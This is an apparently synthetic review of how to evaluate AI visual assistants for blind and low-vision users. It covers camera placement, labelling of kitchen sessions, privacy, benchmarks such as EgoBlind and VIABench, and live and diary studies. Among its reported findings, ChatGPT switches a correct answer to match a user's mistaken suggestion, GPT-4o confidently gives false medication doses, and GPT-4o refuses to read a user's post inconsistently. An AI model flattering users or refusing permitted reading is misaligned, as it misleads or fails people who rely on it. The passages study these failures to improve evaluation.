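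In *Assessing the resilience of portable vision tests to an uncontrolled home environment*, Reddingius, Rathore and colleagues (2026) found that lighting had almost no effect on scores in two tests of contrast sensitivity, the ability to distinguish similar shades. One test was on paper and the other on a tablet, and light levels ranged from near darkness to more than 2,600 lux. Scores on the paper test were clearly worse only for three people who took it when it was so dark they could barely see the sheet, and above about 11 lux more light made no real difference. The tablet scores did not depend on the room's lighting.

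However, the participants and tests were very different. Reddingius and colleagues tested 107 people aged 18 to 30 with normal sight, in a furnished flat on a university campus. Older people often need more light. Distance also matters. Reddingius and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which raising the light from 9 to 900 lux greatly improved scores on a contrast chart four metres away but had no significant effect at one metre. Their own participants held both tests within arm's reach. In *Does the optimal level of illumination improve both visual functions*, schoolchildren with low vision could make out finer detail as the light rose from 125 to 2,000 lux.

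Bhorade and colleagues' results are more relevant to a kitchen assistant, because many users with low vision are older and have an eye disease. A cook who can find the salt by sight at noon may have to ask for it in the evening, so evening sessions may contain different requests as well as darker images. The team should count the requests separately from the model's errors. For a cook with no light perception, a drop in accuracy after dark is more likely to come from the camera, unless the household is also busier or the cook is more tired.

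### Chest, head and glasses cameras

If the product has its own camera, the team should record with it in its normal position. Otherwise, a camera worn on the chest is a reasonable default for cooking. *Towards Storytelling from Visual Lifelogging* (2015) summarises earlier research in which chest cameras moved less than head cameras and gave a good view of the space where the hands work. Head cameras had a wider view and followed the wearer's attention, but they were the most sensitive to movement.

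Users differ on where they prefer to wear the camera. In *A Contextual Inquiry of People with Vision Impairments in Cooking* (2024), participants tried cameras on the chest, head and wrist. Eight preferred the chest, partly because a camera on the head or hand might hit something, and four preferred the head because they could move more freely. Participants also worried about splashes, oil, fire and battery life. A chest harness worn near a gas hob needs short straps and a wipeable case.

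People can already buy camera glasses, and their images match what the product will receive. But a head-worn camera points where the face points, and a blind cook has no need to face the chopping board. *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021) reports a related problem: blind wearers' head movements often left a passer-by out of the picture. The researchers suggest that a wide-angle lens could help.

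A wider lens captures more of the scene but makes each object smaller in the picture. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Camera Configuration for Wearable Electronic Travel Aids Supporting Urban Mobility*, simulated this trade-off for a pedestrian with a forward-facing camera. They counted an object as large enough to recognise when it covered 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. With a 90° lens, a bench stayed above that size for 17.5 seconds but left the picture 1.9 seconds too early. With a 170° lens, it was large enough for only 5.1 seconds. They judged 120° the best compromise, with the bench large enough for 12.5 seconds and leaving the picture 1.0 second too early. Adding a camera that pointed 60° downwards kept a low bollard usefully visible for another 1.3 seconds.

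The simulation used street objects, a perfect lens and fixed routes, so 120° is only a starting point for kitchens. The geometry behind it is still useful. For an object near the centre of the picture,

width in pixels = (object width × image width in pixels) ÷ (2 × distance × tan(θ/2)),

where θ is the horizontal field of view. Suppose a chest camera is 50 cm from the chopping board and records images 1,920 pixels wide. At 120°, it covers about 1.7 metres of worktop, and a 5 cm garlic bulb is 55 pixels across. At 90°, it covers 1 metre and the bulb is 96 pixels across. Either is enough to recognise garlic. But a letter 3 mm wide on a packet is about 3 pixels across at 120° and 6 at 90°, which is probably too few to read.

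The team should therefore keep the original files. Li and colleagues recorded the OSCAR sessions at about 5,200 pixels wide and reduced them to 1080p, normally 1,920 pixels wide, for scoring. The smaller files were adequate for tracking steps, but at the original width the same letter, filmed with a 120° lens, would be about 9 pixels across and perhaps legible. Anyone testing label reading on the smaller files could blame the model for errors caused by low resolution.

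Few studies have compared camera positions fairly. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025) notes that researchers usually test one complete system with one camera position, so the sensor, software and position all differ between studies. A pilot can avoid this by having two or three cooks wear a chest camera and camera glasses at the same time. The cook, dish and light are then identical, so the team can compare the two framing scores directly. Ideally, both cameras should have the same field of view and resolution. If they don't, the team should crop and resize the images to match.

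### Labelling everything the cook does

Unlike OSCAR, a live assistant also has to handle the time between recipe steps, so the labels need to cover the whole session, including searching, rechecking and cleaning.

The following table gives a possible set of labels and an invented 30-minute session. For a recipe step, the assistant is right if it identifies the correct step. For the other labels, it is right if it recognises that the cook has paused the recipe.

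| Label | When to use it | Minutes | Minutes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe step | The cook carries out a step or waits for one to finish, such as onions softening | 18 | 14.4 |
| Searching | The cook is trying to find an ingredient, tool or bin | 4 | 1 |
| Rechecking | The cook touches something to confirm what or where it is, without changing it | 2 | 0 |
| Cleaning | The cook wipes, washes up or throws something away | 3 | 1 |
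| Interruption | The cook deals with a phone call, a visitor, a child or a pet | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 30 | 17.4 |

The assistant is 80% accurate during the recipe steps, so it is right for 14.4 of those 18 minutes. It is wrong for 9 of the other 12. Over the whole session, its accuracy is

(14.4 + 3) ÷ 30 = 58%.

A tracker that always named a step, as OSCAR did, would score 80% if the evaluation covered only the recipe steps. It would score 48% overall because it would get none of the other 12 minutes right.

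The overall figure also depends on how much of the session each label covers. If the cook had taken another ten-minute phone call and the assistant had correctly treated it as a pause, its accuracy would have risen to 69% (27.4 ÷ 40) without any improvement in tracking. Researchers should therefore publish the accuracy for each label as well as the overall figure.

Actions can overlap. A cook may search for a plate while bacon fries, and an assistant that stops tracking the bacon could be dangerous. Labellers can use one track for what the hands are doing ("searching") and another for anything cooking unattended ("frying bacon"). The team has to decide before scoring whether the assistant must report both. If the worn camera misses an action, the labellers should identify it from the second camera and note that it was out of view, so that the test keeps the minutes that are hardest for the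 assistant.

Finer labels take much more work. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 labels 89,977 actions in 100 hours of video, or about 15 a minute, each with a verb and a noun. At that rate, the nine hours from the six homes would need around 8,100 labels. The five broad labels are enough to find out when a tracker goes wrong, and the team can then add finer labels to those passages.

Vague labels also produce disagreement. Starke and colleagues tried to convert what participants said into six levels of difficulty, but different observers chose different levels. Agreement reached 89% when they instead recorded whether the person could complete the task alone. For the kitchen recordings, two people should label a few sessions separately and rewrite any definition they apply differently. Only the cook may know whether they were searching or rechecking when they touched the tomato bowl, so it helps to ask them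 the same day. Asking the cook to narrate throughout would make labelling easier, but it could change how they work and give the model spoken clues. It could also make them uncomfortable, as four people in Starke and colleagues' study said that talking to themselves had made them self-conscious.

### Privacy in home recordings

A kitchen camera can record a visitor's face, a prescription or a bank letter. The audio may contain private conversations or a screen reader reading a text message aloud.

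Everyone who lives in the home should agree before the first session, and a parent or guardian should agree for a child. Starke and colleagues told participants to get spoken consent from anyone they recorded in a private space, and gave them handouts to explain the study to the public. A visitor who arrives during cooking can't reasonably read a consent form, so the cook should be able to pause both cameras by touch, and the researchers should delete any recording of a visitor who doesn't agree. One participant in *A Contextual Inquiry of People with Vision Impairments in Cooking* preferred a fixed camera because a worn one could also record their other activities, so the cook should take off a worn camera as soon as the cooking ends.

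Putting private papers in a folder changes the room slightly, but publishing someone's medical details would be much worse. The team should log that the papers were there. If the test includes reading post or medicine labels, they can supply invented letters and empty packets with fictional names.

The participant then needs a way to review footage that they may not be able to see. *AccessShare* notes that the app for collecting ORBIT's videos told blind contributors when a recording had failed a quality or privacy check and asked them to record it again. This told them about problems but didn't give them much control. For a home session, a researcher can write a timed description that mentions every person, document, screen and room in view, as well as anything embarrassing, such as a stain or a state of undress. The participant can go through the description with the soundtrack and choose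 what to delete. They should also be able to ask a sighted person they trust to check the video. An AI description could speed this up, but it might miss a private detail such as a letter by the kettle, and using an outside company's AI would mean sharing the footage with that company.

Blurring faces and documents protects people but can remove material the test needs. If software blurs all text, nobody can use the recording to test label reading. The team could store the original under restricted access and publish a version with only private text blurred. The team should also silence private speech, since a voice can identify someone even when their face is hidden.

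Participants need time to think about sharing their recordings before they decide. *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023) asked blind participants for their views on data sharing before asking whether and how to share their own study data. The consent form can offer separate choices for use by the original team, use by approved researchers and public release. It should also ask separately about video, sound and the use of recordings to train commercial models. Participants who refuse to share should still receive their full payment.

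The consent form must also explain the limits of withdrawal. The team can delete its own copies and ask approved researchers to delete theirs, but it can't recall a video that strangers have downloaded. A waiting period of a few weeks between the review and any public release gives participants time to change their minds. The team may also want to keep some recordings private so that developers cannot train on them. It should withhold every recording from the homes it chooses, because a model trained on one session from a kitchen may have already learned the room and the cook's habits when it is tested on another.

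## Scoring help given on live video

The labelled home recordings can show whether an assistant identifies the right step. An assistant that talks to the cook throughout a session needs further tests, because a correct remark can come too late or interrupt unnecessarily. Suppose a tea towel lies against the hob for six seconds of a 30-minute session. If a tester checks one frame per second, an assistant that never speaks is right on 1,794 of 1,800 frames, or 99.7%, even though it never warns the cook that the towel could catch fire.

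### Measures for continuous help

Before scoring, labellers mark every event that calls for an alert, and the earliest and latest times an alert would be useful. They also mark each request, each wrong instruction and each period when the task is out of the camera's view. The table lists a measure for each kind of help, with results from an invented 30-minute session.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
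|---|---|---|
| Alerts on time | Needed alerts that came within their time window ÷ all needed alerts | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| False alerts per hour | Alerts that no event called for ÷ hours of use | 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 |
| Promised alerts kept | Alerts the user asked for and received ÷ alerts the user asked for that fell due | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Time to a usable answer | Seconds from the end of the first request until the user has heard enough to act | Median of 9 |
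| Repeat requests | Times the user had to ask again ÷ number of original requests | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Recovery from error | Wrong instructions that the assistant corrected within 30 seconds ÷ all wrong instructions | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Camera warnings | Blocked or badly aimed periods with a warning within 5 seconds ÷ all such periods | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% |

The time to a usable answer is measured from when the user first asks, even if they have to repeat the question. If the assistant replies "let me look" after one second and reads out the oven temperature after nine, the time is nine seconds. Requests that never get a usable answer need a separate count, since leaving them out would make an assistant that answers only easy questions look fast.

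The number of false alerts per hour measures how often the assistant interrupts someone unnecessarily. Zandi and colleagues cite research in which too much information from electronic aids measurably worsened people's navigation. Repeated alerts about a real hazard need a separate label, since a user may welcome a second reminder after a minute that the hob is still on, but not five reminders in ten seconds.

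It is better not to combine these measures into one score, because a fast answer about the salt would then offset a missed warning about a hot pan. Testers should also report dangerous events separately from minor ones.

### Answering questions during a video

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoBlind*, tested whether models could answer questions that a blind person might ask partway through a video, using only the footage up to that point. They downloaded 478 long videos that blind and visually impaired people had published on platforms such as Bilibili and TikTok, and divided them into 1,329 clips averaging 40 seconds. Their summary gives the number of clips as 1,392, probably because someone swapped two digits.

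Only 541 questions came from the videos. GPT-4o wrote another 16,560 while acting as a blind user, and 63 sighted volunteers helped cut these to 5,080, most of them edited. Then 111 blind volunteers rated how likely someone would be to ask each of about 1,500 questions, and added around 300 of their own. The final set has 5,311 questions, so blind people asked at most about 16% of them in their own words.

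University students wrote the reference answers, about three per question. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each model's answer meant the same as any of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2,565 test questions. Three other students provided the human scores.

| Type of question | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL2.5-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading information | 87.0 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
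| Safety | 91.9 | 58.8 | 57.8 | 54.1 |
| Navigation | 83.1 | 52.6 | 47.7 | 47.4 |
| Social communication | 94.7 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 43.1 |
| Using tools | 70.4 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 72.5 |
| Other resources | 96.6 | 62.4 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| Overall | 87.4 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 55.0 |

The models come closest to human performance on questions about using tools, probably because general knowledge of appliances helps. They do much worse when the answer depends on where the user is. One user standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest bridge. None of the models' answers mentioned that the user was already on it, and some suggested walking straight ahead or taking a boat.

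Another person asked where the bus stop was. The models answered that it was on the right side of the road, which was correct but didn't help someone who couldn't see the road. The reference answer said the stop was directly in front of the person, five to ten metres away. *PAVE* (2026) describes reference answers rewritten using six criteria from blind and low-vision users, including directions relative to the user's body, safety and brevity. Reference answers like these make it easier to mark down replies that are true but unusable.

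EgoBlind also gives credit for abstaining, which Garg and colleagues counted as an error in their captions. "I do not know" makes up 10.7% of the reference answers, often because the camera missed the object or the picture was too poor.

Most of the questions need very little video. When GPT-4o received only the frame from the moment of the question, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. On safety questions, it fell from 58.8% to 52.5%, presumably because a still image doesn't show which way a car is moving. The test gives no credit for speed and never requires a model to speak without being asked.

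### Alerts and guided tasks in VIABench

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests alerts and multi-turn guidance as well as questions. Its 761 videos total almost 47 hours. Blind and visually impaired creators published 530 of them on YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin. Public videos contain few examples of someone following instructions to complete a task, so sighted annotators role-played the other 231, which average about 45 seconds each.

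In the guided tasks, the user asks for help with something that takes several steps, such as checking how long a washing machine has left. At one point in that example, the right response is to ask the user to move the camera closer. GPT-5 did this and explained how to reduce the glare, while Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly reported 25 minutes. Two openly available models replied that the control panel showed the remaining time.

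For alerts, the model has to decide when to speak. There are 21 kinds of alert, including ones for obstacles, stairs, traffic lights, straying off a path and a hand over the lens. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Questions | Guided tasks | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8 | 43.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 43.5 | 19.2 |
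| InternVL3.5-8B | 39.5 | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| LiveCC | 37.1 | 22.0 | 3.1 |

GPT-5's overall score is only 28.8, although the plain average of its three scores is 45.5, so alerts evidently carry most of the weight.

To score alerts, annotators marked a time window for each event. For an obstacle, it opens when the user first needs a warning and closes when they can no longer avoid the obstacle or it has gone. An alert within the window counts as a detection, and GPT-5 gives its wording a mark from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the reference alert. The score is

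(sum of the marks for detected events ÷ number of all events) × 100.

The score equals the percentage of events detected multiplied by the average mark for those alerts. InternVL3.5-8B detected 43.0% of events and scored 18.5, so its average mark was about 0.43. LiveCC, a model built to comment on video as it plays, detected 75.8% but scored only 3.1, for an average mark of 0.04. It produces comments almost constantly, so one usually falls within the window, but that comment is rarely the right warning.

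The formula has no penalty for false alerts. Suppose two assistants each give the same 12 good alerts during an hour with 20 events, but one also gives 3 false alerts and the other gives 300. They get the same score, although most people would switch off the second within minutes. Liu and colleagues told annotators to mark every event, so a future test could count the alerts outside the windows and publish a false alert rate from the same videos.

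### Warnings about a blocked camera

An assistant that can't see the scene properly should tell the user, who may otherwise take silence to mean that the way is clear. VIABench scores warnings about a partly blocked lens separately from warnings about an unusable view, such as when the camera faces the sky. GPT-5 scored 25.7 on blocked lenses and 42.9 on unusable views, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1 and 63.6. Both scored lower on obstacles, GPT-5 at 18.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 16.6.

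The assistant also has to work out why information isn't visible. *VisAssist* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) tested models on videos filmed by visually impaired people. The models could not tell whether information was absent or obscured by poor filming, which led to dangerous hallucinations. If a packet has no date on the side facing the camera, the user should turn it over, but if the date is blurred, they should hold the packet still. A scorer should check whether the warning gives the right remedy, as well as when it comes.

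### How long an alert takes to reach the user

VIABench's windows are more generous than they look. Liu and colleagues normally want an obstacle alert when the obstacle is within 1.5 to 2 metres in front of the user. A user walking at one metre per second would cover two metres in two seconds. One sample alert reads "A stone is in front of your left, please take care." At 150 words per minute, the user would hear only "A stone is in front" before reaching the stone.

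The model also needs time to produce the alert. With 32 frames of video and one graphics processor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds per response and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. This delay doesn't lower the score, because the test uses the timestamp of the frame that triggered the alert. A live test should measure when the user has heard both the hazard and its direction, which would favour a short alert such as "stone, left" over a polite sentence.

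### AI judges for live help

AI judges make it practical to mark thousands of free-form answers, but small differences in wording can be dangerous. An answer could describe a station correctly except for the direction of the escalator and still match most of the reference answer. Liu and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 separate marking instructions for each kind of alert, covering details such as an obstacle's type, position and state. Xiao and colleagues adjusted their judge's instructions until its agreement with human reviewers reached 0.88. If this means the judge and the reviewers agreed on 88% of answers, about one mark in eight would differ from a person's, which would make the 3.3-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash less convincing.

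In VIABench, GPT-5 also scores its own answers and may give higher scores to wording like its own. It leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.6 points on alerts and 4.1 on questions, so a slight bias could change the ranking. Only a much larger bias could explain its lead of more than 20 points over the openly available models on questions.

A second judge from another company would help show whether this happens. Testers can also check a judge by altering good answers, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or "red" and "green", and counting how many it still accepts. People should also score a sample of the answers, including all those about traffic and stairs.

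### Other limits of the VIABench scores

The videos are real, but their creators chose to publish them. These people are likely to be comfortable with a camera, and they may leave out a dull 20-minute search or a trip that went badly. Liu and colleagues then selected clips that met their quality standards. Xiao and colleagues removed passages with obvious staging, large subtitles or special effects, and noted that the published videos had higher resolution than footage in a comparable collection from sighted people. Recordings that ordinary users make for a study would probably include more mundane problems.

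The role-played videos are limited in a different way, because the annotators acting in them were sighted. They had watched many real videos before imitating how blind people move and hold a camera, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between the recordings and real behaviour. GPT-5's score of 51.7 on guided tasks is therefore weaker evidence of how well it helps blind users than its 62.9 on questions.

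The alert scores also reflect differences in how the researchers ran the models. Most of the openly available models processed the video in one pass, with a standing question about whether to warn the user. At each frame, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would answer yes, based on that frame and the ones before it. They could not do this with GPT-5, GPT-4o or Gemini, so they gave those models one frame per second, and the models judged each frame without the earlier ones.

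It is hard to tell from a single frame whether someone is straying off a path or a cyclist is approaching. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher on alerts if it had also been given the preceding seconds of video, and the 3.4-point gap between it and InternVL3.5-8B is not a fair comparison of the models.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. The *VIABench* data is on Hugging Face, so developers can run the test again. They should give every model the same preceding footage where possible and report false alerts and response times with the original score.

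### Why recorded video cannot test a whole conversation

Because recorded footage doesn't change in response to a model's guidance, VIABench gives the model the reference replies from all the earlier turns. A model that would have sent the user to the wrong side of the room therefore starts the next turn as if it had given the right instruction. This is a reasonable way to test a single reply, but it can't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. Suppose a task needs five correct instructions in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without recovery, the user would complete the task 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the model corrected most of its mistakes, the success rate could be much higher.

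A recording also can't answer the assistant's questions, so testers need live sessions.

### Live video chat in unfamiliar places

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) observed eight people using the video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's voice assistant in December 2024. Six were blind and two had low vision. Each two-hour session included up to nine tasks in and around an unfamiliar building. Four tasks involved objects, such as sorting spray bottles and choosing the juice with the fewest calories. The others included finding an umbrella, a lift and a sheltered bench. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when necessary for safety.

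The assistant did well when the object was still and clearly in view. For one participant, it correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. When glare hid the label on another participant's bar, the assistant suggested tilting the bar away from the light and then read the text.

ChatGPT did badly when it had to speak without a new question. One participant asked it to say when it could read the label on a spice bottle. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it. Scoring each answer separately could give most of those replies full marks.

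The assistant also gave in to mistaken suggestions. It correctly identified two ruby grapefruit sprays, but when the participant asked whether they might be peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and told her that the label said so. Testers can check for this by asking "Are you sure it isn't...?" after correct answers and counting how often the assistant changes its answer.

Whether an alert was useful also depended on the user's other aids. In hallways, participants with canes rarely asked about obstacles the cane would find, and asked about lifts and signs instead. VIABench's usual obstacle zone extends about 50 centimetres to either side of the user, and Liu and colleagues note that a cane typically checks this space. Some alerts that earn points for obstacles in this zone may be unnecessary for a cane user.

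Chang and colleagues did not require participants to finish the tasks and did not report success rates. Their study is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how often they happen or whether the current version of ChatGPT still has them.

### AROMA in the kitchen

Ning and colleagues tested their cooking assistant, AROMA, with eight blind and low-vision people, who each cooked one of three dishes from a video recipe. Participants could use their own kitchen or another place they preferred. AROMA answers cooks' questions and alerts them when images from a wearable camera suggest they have departed from the recipe.

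The paper's example scenario shows why such alerts are hard to score. A cook boils water for pasta, and AROMA points out that she hasn't added salt. A scorer would have to know whether she had added salt out of view and decide on the last useful moment for the alert, perhaps when she drains the pasta. Later she holds up a piece of onion and asks whether it is thin enough, and AROMA tells her that the recipe uses thicker pieces. Whether the answer is usable depends on how she holds up the onion and what she does next.

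Letting people choose a dish makes the session more realistic but total cooking times harder to compare, since one recipe may take longer than another. Time to a usable answer and false alerts per hour are easier to compare across dishes.

### Finding a cup with Touvigation

*Touvigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured whether people reached an object. Twelve blind adults looked for a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms of about 150 square metres each. They searched with Touvigation, with Doubao and without an assistant. Doubao is ByteDance's commercial AI assistant. All the participants had used it before, and the researchers tested its July 2026 version. Each person made four attempts of up to four minutes with each method, for 144 attempts in total. The researchers varied the order of the methods and moved the cup between attempts.

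Touvigation runs on an iPhone in a chest harness. An AI model helps identify the cup, and the phone then tracks its position in a 3D map of the room, even when the cup is out of view. At first the user hears clock directions and a number of steps based on their own stride. Within about 75 centimetres of the cup, the directions guide the user's hand instead, with phrases such as "two palms to the left". Identifying an object took an average of 3.2 seconds in a pilot, but the phone updates the directions about ten times a second. It speaks less often, so that small body movements don't produce a stream of "left" and "right".

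| Result | Touvigation | Doubao | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cup | 48 of 48 | 28 of 48 (58%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Chose the wrong object | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average time, with failures as 240 seconds | 78 s | 170 s | 106 s |
| Average time, successes only | 78 s | 123 s | 82 s |
| Workload rating (0–100, lower is better) | 24.2 | 50.1 | 43.5 |

On successful attempts, people were about as fast without an assistant as with Touvigation, so its main advantages were reliability and less effort. When every failure is counted as 240 seconds, someone who confidently picks up the wrong object after a minute gets the same time as someone who is still searching, so the separate counts in the table are more useful.

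The comparison between Doubao and no assistant is unfair because only people searching without an assistant received a hint, such as "on a table" or "beside the chair". Doubao may therefore be less harmful than the fall from 85% to 58% suggests, and it might even have helped if everyone had received the hint. Touvigation's lead over unassisted search is more impressive because its users did better without a hint.

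The perfect score also comes from only 48 attempts, by 12 people looking for one kind of object. Even if the attempts were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with no failures. Participants practised clock directions for two minutes beforehand, which would have helped mainly with Touvigation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that moved furniture, poor lighting or a slow network could make its directions wrong.

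None of these live studies tested Google's Guided Vision, which came out later. A new comparison could reuse the two-room design with several kinds of object and give everyone the same hint. Researchers could also move the cup after the assistant has found it, or cover the lens for ten seconds, and time how long the assistant takes to detect the change and guide the user correctly again.

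## Following use in daily life with diaries and logs

In a diary study, people record each use themselves soon afterwards, because no researcher is there to set tasks and notice mistakes as in the live sessions. Software logs add details that people forget or don't think worth mentioning. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used both diaries and logs in their two-week study, and found that participants trusted an assistant that often gave them false answers.

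### Setting up the app and the entries

Researchers can build their own app or ask people to use a commercial one. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built their own, VisionPal, because researchers cannot collect usage data from products such as Be My AI. VisionPal saved the photo and the conversation even if the user skipped the survey at the end. It used a single version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, so a model update could not change the results during the study.

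An app's instructions to its AI model can affect how people use the app. In VisionPal, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to describe each photo in one sentence so that people would ask for more. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, and they would probably have asked fewer if the first descriptions had been longer.

The survey has to be short because people fill it in while cooking or boarding a plane. VisionPal's survey had six questions: how satisfied the user was, how much they trusted the information, where they were, what they had wanted to know, whether anything had gone wrong, and whether they had other comments. The question about what they had wanted to know is essential for judging the reply, because a photo of a ready meal, for example, doesn't show whether the person wanted the flavour or the cooking time.

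A survey that opens after each use of an app lets people answer while their memory is fresh, but it misses days when they don't use the app. *Older adults' compliance with mobile ecological momentary assessments* calls this event-based sampling. Time-based sampling instead prompts people at random moments within set intervals. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people received phone surveys of both kinds for nine days and answered 63% of them. They were somewhat more likely to answer after an event, such as a walk, than at a random time. A diary study can collect most of its data with event-based surveys and add one question each evening about help the person wanted but didn't seek.

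In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use their phone app for about a week. The app outlines kerbs, cars and other outdoor objects on the screen for people with low vision. In a daily survey, the researchers asked anyone who had not used the app that day why not.

They also logged how long each session lasted, merging periods of use less than five minutes apart and dropping sessions shorter than ten seconds. One man opened the app 28 times in a single 36-minute session because he thought it unsafe to watch the screen while walking. He stopped at junctions and driveways, scanned them, and closed the app before moving on. Without that explanation, the log could look like a record of repeated crashes.

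To protect privacy, Wu and colleagues did not save the camera feed, so they could not count the app's errors. Every participant's median rating for the app's accuracy was at least 3 out of 5. On a separate set of street photographs, the underlying model had missed 79% of pedestrian crossings. The two results can't be compared directly because the streets were different, but the ratings alone would barely reveal such a weakness. A team that wants to measure correctness has to save at least some images, with consent.

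A diary study also needs a training session beforehand and an interview afterwards. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had each person submit a practice entry during an hour-long video call, and the app then sent daily reminders. Before the interview, a researcher read the person's diary and marked entries to discuss. Participants could reopen their entries in the app during the interview, which helped them remember what had happened. One of the most useful questions is what the person did with the information, because a wrong dosage matters much more if they followed it.

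### Judging the answers separately from the ratings

Sighted coders can check the replies against the saved photos. They first decide whether each question could be answered from the photo. In an example from Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, a photo shows whether a cat is awake but not what emotion it feels.

If a question is answerable, the coders then classify the reply. Suppose a packet says to heat a meal for four minutes and let it stand for one, and the user asks how to cook it. "Heat for four minutes" is partially correct, because it leaves out the standing time but says nothing false. "Heat for four minutes and stand for five" is partially incorrect, and "heat for nine minutes" is incorrect. Abstentions, replies that don't address the question and technical failures each have their own category.

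Three of the researchers coded two participants' diaries together, then divided up the rest, and one of them reviewed all the codes. This keeps the coding consistent, but it doesn't measure how often two coders would disagree, and the researchers report no agreement score. It would be better for two coders to label the same sample separately, without seeing the user's ratings, and compare their labels before discussing them.

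The researchers classified replies to only 549 of the 626 questions, those they considered answerable. The other 77 included questions about very blurred photos and close-ups, where a good assistant would have abstained or asked for another picture. They note that GPT-4o tended to give confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. Future studies should also classify replies to unanswerable questions.

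### Two weeks with GPT-4o

The 20 participants made 551 entries between October and December 2024. About two thirds came from their own homes or those of family and friends. A Paralympic athlete used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. A man who was moving house photographed his boxes and asked where a particular delivery was. Another man, who makes clay sculptures, wanted to know how they would look to a sighted person.

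GPT-4o's first descriptions were very accurate, and 92% contained no hallucinations. They averaged 2.9 on a scale where 3 meant no hallucinations, 2 meant one, and 1 meant more than one. GPT-4o's answers to follow-up questions were much worse.

| Reply to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Partially correct | 35 | 6% |
| Partially incorrect | 43 | 8% |
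| Incorrect | 79 | 14% |
| Abstained | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3% |

GPT-4o gave false information in 122 replies (22.2%) and abstained on 10.8% of the questions. If the 77 unanswerable questions are included, the share of false replies could range from 19% to 32%, depending on how many of the replies to them were false.

Questions about text and graphics were the most common (156) and produced the most errors. GPT-4o gave false information in 54 replies (34.6%) and abstained in 28. False information appeared in 46% of its replies about text, excluding abstentions, ignored questions and technical failures. For questions about visual features such as colour, 77% of its replies were correct.

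The task partly explains the contrast with the first descriptions. A one-sentence description of a medicine bottle can leave out the small print and still get the top score, but when the user asks for the dosage, the model has to give a specific number. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suspect that training on human feedback rewards answers that sound helpful and discourages admissions of uncertainty.

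All of the abstentions came after questions that the photo could answer, so few of them protected the user from a bad photo. GPT-4o often refused because it treated the content as sensitive, but it did so inconsistently. For example, it read one man a letter about his salary in full but refused to read another man's post.

### Why satisfied users may have wrong answers

Participants rated their satisfaction 4.13 out of 5 on average, between "somewhat satisfied" and "very satisfied". Trust averaged 3.76, close to "trustworthy". Of the 446 rated entries, only 31 had a satisfaction score of 1 or 2, and only 26 had a trust score of 1 or 2.

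These figures suggest that many of the 122 false replies did not lower the user's rating, but we can't tell exactly how many because people rated whole entries, which might contain several answers, and about a fifth of entries had no rating. The paper also gives no separate average ratings for entries with and without false answers. Future studies should publish these averages, which would show directly whether trust falls when the assistant is wrong.

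The low ratings typically came from people who found out that the app had made a mistake. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Another asked whether some cheese had blue mould. The app said no, but a friend who was there could see it.

Users had no such warning of other errors. GPT-4o got medication doses wrong, for example by confusing 100 mg with 200 mg, and gave incorrect cooking times and temperatures. Both doses sound plausible, and the tablets feel the same. Someone who undercooks a meal may discover the problem later and attribute it to the microwave instead of GPT-4o.

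Satisfaction therefore depends on the errors that people notice:

noticed errors = error rate × share of errors noticed.

Users may well prefer the less accurate of two assistants if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose one assistant gives false answers 10% of the time, and users notice 80% of them because the mistakes are obvious, such as describing a quiet kitchen as a crowded street. Users then notice errors in 8% of its answers. A second assistant is wrong 25% of the time, mostly about numbers on labels, and users notice only 20% of its errors, or 5% of its answers.

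Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because a correct answer can be tedious to get. One participant complained that using VisionPal was "like pulling teeth". An inaccurate description can also be useful. In an earlier diary study, an app described the sermon notes on a church pew as "a white device" on a wooden cabinet. The user worked out that it was probably paper and rated the description 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

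A diary can separate these cases by also asking after each use, "Did you check the answer, and how?" and "Did you act on it?" If trust falls after false answers that people checked but stays high after those they didn't check, the problem is that the errors are hard to detect.

### Comparison with an older captioning model

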